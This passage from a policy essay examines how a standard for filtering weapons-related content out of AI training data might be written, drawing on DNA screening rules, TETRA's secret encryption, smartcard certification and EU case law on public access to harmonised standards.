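Its most useful idea for filtering is an official category for disputed cases. Beal and Alexanian, who lead the consortium, argue that manufacturers resist enforcement when a regulator might later punish an honest judgement. If a standard marks the disputed sequences, an auditor can test manufacturers only on the rest. A filtering standard could likewise sort example documents into those to remove, those to keep and those on which specialists disagree. Alder would then know which mistakes could lose it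 a certificate, and the drafters could publish the standard before settling every argument about dual-use biology.

Birch could keep every disputed document, including some that most specialists would remove. Programs can also agree because they make the same mistake, which is more likely for text classifiers if their developers all used labels from similar language models.

### From sequences to sentences

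A program can screen DNA by lining up an ordered sequence with a known one and counting the matching letters. Text filters can't rely on this method because two documents can describe the same synthesis route in different languages without sharing a phrase. A developer therefore needs a classifier to judge what a text means. A list of dangerous subjects still helps, but a list of names alone would be as imprecise as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*.

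The difference is smaller than it appears, since the DNA programs also struggle when they must determine what a gene does rather than which organism it comes from. But their developers can draw test sequences from public databases, and no equivalent collection exists for weapons text.

If a vaccine laboratory orders a toxin gene, the manufacturer can also question the laboratory, verify it, and ship the gene to that customer alone. A developer filtering training data has no such customer to check. Once a model has been trained on a document, the knowledge is available to everyone who can get past the model's safeguards, or to anyone at all if the developer releases the weights. The developer must decide once for all users whether to include the document, usually without a person reading it.

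A training-data standard would also lack the legal support that ISO 20688-2 has. Export controls in more than 50 countries already require manufacturers to know when they ship certain sequences abroad, so the official lists existed before ISO wrote its clause. No comparable law lists texts that a developer must keep out of a corpus. A data standard could not usefully copy ISO's reference to "an internationally recognised database", because no such database of hazardous documents exists.

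### Biosecurity Data Levels as a possible list

The Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and co-authors proposed in *Science* in 2026 could supply part of the missing list. They would sort biological data into tiers by risk, with stricter controls on the higher tiers. A filtering standard could refer to the levels as manufacturers refer to export control lists. It might require developers to exclude the top tier and recommend excluding the one below. The body that maintained the levels could revise them without reopening the standard.

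The scheme would suit models trained on biological data better than language models. A laboratory can label a dataset before sharing it, whereas a web corpus is full of copied, translated and summarised material that nobody has labelled. A developer would still need a classifier to recognise a forum post that explained a restricted result, and could not work out the post's score from the original dataset's level.

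The levels would also leave out chemical, nuclear and cyber material. For chemistry, drafters could start from the Australia Group's control lists, but these name substances, and a filter built on the names would also remove toxicology papers and pesticide safety advice. Cyber material is even harder to filter, because the same explanation of a software flaw can help someone attack a system or repair it.

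## Standards that keep part of their content secret, and the European rule of public access

ISO 20688-2 can rely on official lists of names, which are safe to publish. A filtering standard would also have to specify which details make a chemistry paper dangerous, so that two specialists could agree on whether a document belongs in a training corpus. A clear account of those details would also help someone trying to build a weapon, because it would pick out the few facts that matter from a very large literature.

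Some parts of a filtering standard would be much riskier to publish than others:

| Part of the standard | Harm from publishing it |
|---|---|
| Names of the subjects to exclude | Very little, since export control lists already name most of them |
| Limit on the residual rate, and the sampling method | None |
| Criteria for borderline documents | Some, if they explain which details matter |
| Search terms and the classifier | Some, since they show how to word a document so that the filter misses it |
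| Labelled examples of hazardous documents | A great deal |
| Planted documents for testing a filter | A great deal, and developers could also prepare for the test |

Standards bodies have faced similar choices before, mostly in security engineering.

### TETRA: 28 years without outside scrutiny

Terrestrial Trunked Radio, or TETRA, is a radio system for police forces, ambulance crews, armies and railways. ETSI standardised it in 1995, and it is now used in over 100 countries, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*. ETSI published much of the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret. To get them, a company had to qualify as a "bona fide" party and sign a confidentiality agreement, and manufacturers had to protect the algorithms inside their products. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue described this as "public standard, secret crypto" in *All Cops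 Are Broadcasting* (2023), the slides for a conference talk.

In 2023 Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of Midnight Blue published five vulnerabilities in TETRA, a radio system that police officers and soldiers had relied on for 28 years. They had recovered its algorithms from a commercial radio. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who revisits the case in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025), argues that the flaws stayed unknown for so long because the algorithms were secret.

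The secrecy probably did more to keep the specifications from academics who would have reported flaws than from hostile governments. Midnight Blue pointed out that many companies in many countries had legitimate copies, and that several of these companies had since merged or changed hands. It concluded that the most capable adversaries probably already had the specifications, through a domestic manufacturer or through theft.

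Buyers also had no good way of judging what they had bought. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that ETSI designed different algorithms for different customers, including one for European police, military and intelligence agencies and another for the same kinds of users elsewhere. Midnight Blue called a weakness in one of the algorithms a deliberate backdoor, while ETSI replied that export controls had determined how strong the encryption could be. On either account, customers without access to the algorithms could not have known about the weakness.

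ETSI's reputation suffered too. It had added three new algorithms in 2022 and kept those secret as well. In the announcement, the chair of the responsible committee said that the European Parliament and Commission used a TETRA system, and that a compromise of its security would be "unthinkable" (ETSI, November 2022). When Midnight Blue's findings appeared the following summer, ETSI at first disputed them, according to Dark Reading. It then asked its members whether to open the new algorithms, which Zetter attributes to the backlash (*Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*). In October 2023 the committee agreed by full consensus to publish both the old and new algorithms.

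ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that public algorithms now protect government networks and open scrutiny helps to uncover flaws. Independent cryptographers have since begun to analyse ETSI's algorithms. ETSI had advised users with sensitive traffic to add a further layer of encryption. In August 2025, Schneier reported that the same researchers had broken one version of that layer, whose specification had also been confidential.

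A filtering standard couldn't simply copy ETSI's remedy. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have tried to design ciphers that stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about them except the key. Publishing a good cipher therefore doesn't make its users less secure. A collection of labelled weapons documents has no key to keep secret, so publishing it would give the dangerous content to anyone who read it.

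A confidential filtering list would still have the drawbacks of other secret standards. If it omitted a whole class of toxins, or its examples led classifiers to remove most papers on tropical diseases, nobody without access to the list could notice, and those with access might have no reason to look. Such mistakes are likely, given how often the DNA screening programs gave conflicting results. A list given to every developer of a large model and all their auditors would also spread about as widely as the TETRA specifications did.

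### Smartcards: a public scoring rule and a restricted catalogue

The chip in a bank card or passport holds secret keys, and its maker must protect them from someone who owns the card and can take it apart in a laboratory. Most makers demonstrate this protection through Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The maker writes down what the product protects against, an approved laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body, usually part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

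At its highest level of vulnerability testing, Common Criteria calls for resistance to attackers with "high attack potential". The phrase is as vague as "hazardous data", and a public companion document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, turns it into a number. For each attack that succeeds, the laboratory awards points for:

- the time it took;
- the expertise it needed;
- how much the attacker had to know about the design;
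- how many cards the attacker used up;
- the equipment;
- whether the attacker needed specially unlocked samples of the chip.

The method assigns points separately for the work of discovering an attack and the work of repeating it, then adds the two. Harder attacks score more points. To pass at the highest level, a card must withstand every attack that the laboratory rates below 31 points. A bank can read the method, compare certificates and argue about whether 31 is the right limit.

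The same document describes the attacks only in general terms. The details are in a separate catalogue, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*, which goes to approved laboratories and others who take part in the evaluations. Certification bodies, laboratories, chip makers and card issuers maintain it together. When a researcher finds a new attack on a chip, the group can add it to the catalogue without revising the ISO standard, and laboratories can try it on the next card they test.

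This arrangement avoids much of what went wrong with TETRA. Competing companies and several governments read the catalogue, so there is a fair chance that one of them will notice an omission. The catalogue also has few readers, because a bank that buys cards needs only the certificate.

Certification has still failed. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that a software library in chips from Infineon, a large German manufacturer, had been producing weak keys for about five years. Certification bodies had certified products containing the library. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on some 760,000 national identity cards. Infineon had kept the library's design secret, and the researchers found the flaw by studying the keys that the chips produced. Laboratories with a restricted catalogue look hardest for the attacks in it, so outsiders need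 a way to check the results.

#### Applying the arrangement to a filter

In a filtering standard, the public text could name the subjects, define recall and set a minimum, such as 95% for each subject. A few approved laboratories would hold the test documents. Unlike a smartcard, a developer's corpus can't be mailed to a laboratory. If the laboratory instead planted its test documents in the corpus, the developer would have copies of them.

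The developer could send the filter instead. A classifier like the one in *Deep Ignorance* needs so little computing power that a laboratory could run it on its own computers. Suppose Alder sends its blocklist and classifier, and the laboratory runs them on 1,000 hazardous documents and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them. The laboratory might report that the filter caught 97% of the biological documents but only 70% of the chemical ones, and wrongly removed 12% of the harmless ones. Alder would learn where its filter needs improvement without seeing any of the test documents.

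The result would describe only the filter. Alder could pass the test and then switch the filter off for a late batch of data, so an auditor would still need Alder's processing logs and a random sample of documents from the corpus.

Borderline cases would be harder to handle. If Alder's chemists believed a test document was harmless, they would have to dispute the result without reading it. The laboratory could let one cleared specialist from Alder read the document on the premises, or leave disputed documents out of the scoring. Leaving them out is safer but would shrink the test, perhaps by a good deal in dual-use biology.

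### Simon and Speck: when members distrust the source

Governments would be an obvious source for a hazard list, since they employ people who know how weapons work and have read the classified literature. The history of two ciphers suggests how other countries might react to such a list.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power, such as sensors, in 2013. US delegates proposed them for ISO/IEC 29192-2, the international standard for ciphers of this kind. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel had resisted the proposal because they feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them.

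Their suspicion had a basis in documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. People came to suspect Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had standardised and ISO had also adopted. NIST withdrew it in 2014. Delegates therefore wanted a full explanation of particular choices the NSA had made in Simon and Speck, and many thought its replies inadequate. The NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, but the committee abandoned the proposal in April 2018.

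The rejection was only partial, because another ISO/IEC committee published both ciphers in standards for radio-frequency identification tags later that year. The delegates had objected because of what they could not rule out. They may have turned away two good ciphers, since nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions.

Simon and Speck were completely public, so any delegate could read and test the algorithms, and many cryptographers did. If delegates rejected a design because of who had made it, even though they could inspect it, they would probably be even warier of a hazard list in a restricted annex from a single government.

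They could reasonably ask whether an American list omits subjects that matter to American defence programmes, or includes commercially useful biology that American companies have already learned. They could ask the same of a Chinese list, and also whether it covers politically unwelcome subjects. The true answers might well be reassuring, but a government can't prove them while its reasons are classified.

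A list from several governments would be easier to accept. The Australia Group's control lists have this advantage, although China and Russia are not members. Experts from several countries could also review a restricted list and publish their conclusion about its scope. A delegate without clearance would then rely on the judgement of an expert from their own country instead of the NSA's.

A restricted annex would also be hard to fit into ISO's procedure, because national members vote on the whole text and the delegates who prepare each vote consult experts at home. Either all of these people would receive the annex, or members would vote on something most of them hadn't read. An annex kept outside the standard, as the smartcard catalogue is, would not need their votes.

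### What IEC Guide 120 offers drafters

IEC Guide 120, *Security aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in publications* (second edition, 2023), is for committees that write security provisions into standards. It recommends that they start by assessing the security risks, consider the whole system over its whole life, and refer to existing security standards where they can instead of inventing their own requirements. It also distinguishes general security publications, which apply across many sectors, from publications for a particular group of products.

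This advice fits a filtering standard quite well. A general publication could define hazardous data and specify how to measure recall, and separate publications could apply both to language models and protein models. JTC 21 already works this way when its dataset standard refers to companion standards on bias and poisoning.

But the guide is about how a standard should help protect a product. It covers mainly cybersecurity and leaves out wider societal security except where that interacts directly with electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover standards whose own text is dangerous. ISO and IEC also sell their standards to anyone who will pay, so they are poorly suited to distributing a confidential annex. A committee that wanted one would have to arrange for someone else to hold it.

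### Why European standards have to be public

European harmonised standards face a much stricter constraint, which comes from two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

The first arose from a building dispute in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The contract required rock that met an Irish standard, which implemented a European harmonised one. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret the European standard, since a private body had written it and compliance was voluntary.

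In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal, because the citation gives it legal effects, above all the presumption of conformity. The Court also relied on the Commission's detailed supervision of the standard-setting process. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had since tightened its procedures. Among other changes, it moved references to harmonised standards from the part of the Official Journal for notices to the part for legislation.

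In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards. Three were on the safety of toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth was on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, which held the copyright, and the EU's General Court agreed.

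The Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024 (C-588/21 P). It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, so an overriding public interest in disclosure outweighed CEN's commercial interests. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law.

Commission policy is moving further toward free public access. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that under the Court's rulings standards should be public, free and accessible, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body. Reforms the Commission proposed in October 2026 would write free access into legislation and provide it through online repositories. They would affect about 3,650 of some 27,000 standards, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de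 euro pe an*, a Romanian news report.

The European rule of public access began to matter for the AI Act when the Official Journal cited EN 18286. By the Commission's reasoning, anyone may now ask to see that standard. A harmonised filtering standard would become just as public on the day the Official Journal cited it, along with any of its annexes.

### Could the public-security exception protect an annex?

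The EU's access regulation, Regulation 1049/2001, has two kinds of exception. Article 4(2) protects commercial interests, among other things, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". Public.Resource.Org won its case because of that clause. Article 4(1)(a), which covers public security, defence and international relations, has no such clause. If disclosure would undermine public security, the institution must refuse, however strong the public interest in disclosure.

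So the argument that won public access to the toy standards would not apply to an annex of weapons examples. The courts also leave the institutions a good deal of discretion here. In *Sison* (C-266/05 P, 2007), a Filipino communist leader sought the documents behind the EU's decision to freeze his assets as a suspected terrorist. The Court of Justice reviewed only whether the Council had followed the procedure, given reasons, got the facts right and avoided any manifest error or misuse of its powers. The Commission would probably win a similar case if it had a biosecurity assessment on file explaining why an annex was dangerous.

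The exception has limits that would influence how drafters organised a standard:

- The Commission would have to explain how disclosure could actually cause harm. A bare statement that the subject is sensitive would not be enough.
- Under Article 4(6), it must release the parts of a document that are not sensitive. It could withhold labelled examples, but not the limit on the residual rate.
- The exception applies only for as long as the content justifies it. As published science catches up, parts of the annex would have to come out.

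A harder case would be an annex compiled entirely from public sources. A campaigner could argue that releasing texts already on the web makes nobody less safe. The Commission could answer that the selection itself is dangerous, because experts have picked out the documents that work. This answer seems right, but a court might want evidence for it.

#### A secret text may not bind anyone

Winning the access case would not settle whether the annex had legal force. In 2005, staff at Vienna airport removed Gottfried Heinrich from a plane because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. The EU's list of prohibited articles was in an unpublished annex to an aviation security regulation. In *Heinrich* (C-345/06, 2009), the Court of Justice held that the aviation annex had no binding force in so far as it sought to impose obligations on individuals.

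In a later case, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), the Court considered an EU directive that required cigarette manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine by ISO methods not published in the Official Journal. It held that the methods did not bind the public generally without publication, but that authorities could rely on them against companies that had access to the official text through their national standards bodies.

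If the same reasoning applied to hazardous data, an authority could enforce a restricted annex against Alder, which had received it, but would struggle to enforce it against Birch, which had never seen it. A harmonised standard is also voluntary, so its annex would mainly determine who gets the presumption of conformity. Only companies with access to the annex could follow it, so a small developer that failed the security checks would have to prove its compliance some other way, while its larger rivals had the presumption. That looks unfair, and the developer could well challenge it.

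After *Heinrich*, the EU found a workable way to keep some aviation security rules secret. It now publishes most of the rules in a regulation and puts the sensitive measures in a separate decision that the Commission addresses to member states. National authorities pass the relevant parts to the airports and airlines that need them, so no standards body has to handle the secret material. A similar decision on training data would need a legal basis, and the AI Act doesn't obviously provide one.

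The procedure for writing standards is another obstacle. CEN and CENELEC could not put a secret annex through the public enquiry with the rest of the text. If they left it out, the national bodies would be approving a standard whose most important part nobody had commented on.

The smartcard arrangement seems the most likely to survive these constraints. The harmonised standard would be public and complete, setting out the subjects, the method and the limits. The test documents would belong to the laboratories and form no part of the standard, so the access judgment would not apply to them. If the Commission held copies, it could still invoke public security to refuse access. However, a developer couldn't check its own conformity with certainty, and two laboratories with different documents might reach different results. The Commission expects tests in harmonised standards to be reproducible,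 so the laboratories would have to compare results on a shared set of documents.

Parliament and the Council could clarify the position while they examine the Commission's proposal on free access. An explicit exemption for security-sensitive annexes, with independent review of each one, would be safer than waiting for a court to decide. The exemption would have to be narrow, because standards bodies that sell their texts would be tempted to use it widely.

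### The Ombudsman's inquiry into who writes the standards

The access judgment covers finished standards, but Corporate Europe Observatory wanted more openness while standards are being drafted. It complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025). The group wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and working documents and its experts to declare their employers and clients, much as the Commission's own expert groups have to.

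The Commission replied in February 2026 that drafts are not EU law until the Official Journal cites them, and that agendas, minutes and experts' contributions never are. It added that it would have to refuse access to preparatory content because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It said it holds no list of the experts' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

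The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committee. In questions answered by the European Commission (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 participants, with more than half from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The categories may explain some of the difference, since an independent expert in one count could be a consultant in the other.

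The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did not accept that the Court had settled the matter. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the Court had taken no position on drafting documents, and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. The inquiry led to the request for transparency that the Ombudsman announced on 27 November. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission, although a refusal would attract criticism in Parliament.

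The outcome matters more for a hazard annex than for an ordinary standard. The public can now read a finished European standard but can't easily find out who wrote it. With a restricted annex, the public couldn't read the text, so the authors' names and employers would be almost the only evidence about whether to trust it. If some of the authors worked for Birch, its competitors would want to know before accepting a definition of hazardous data that left Birch's corpus untouched. But if the names were published, a hostile government would learn whom to approach. A list of the participating institutions and their funding would reveal less and still answer most of the competitors' questions.
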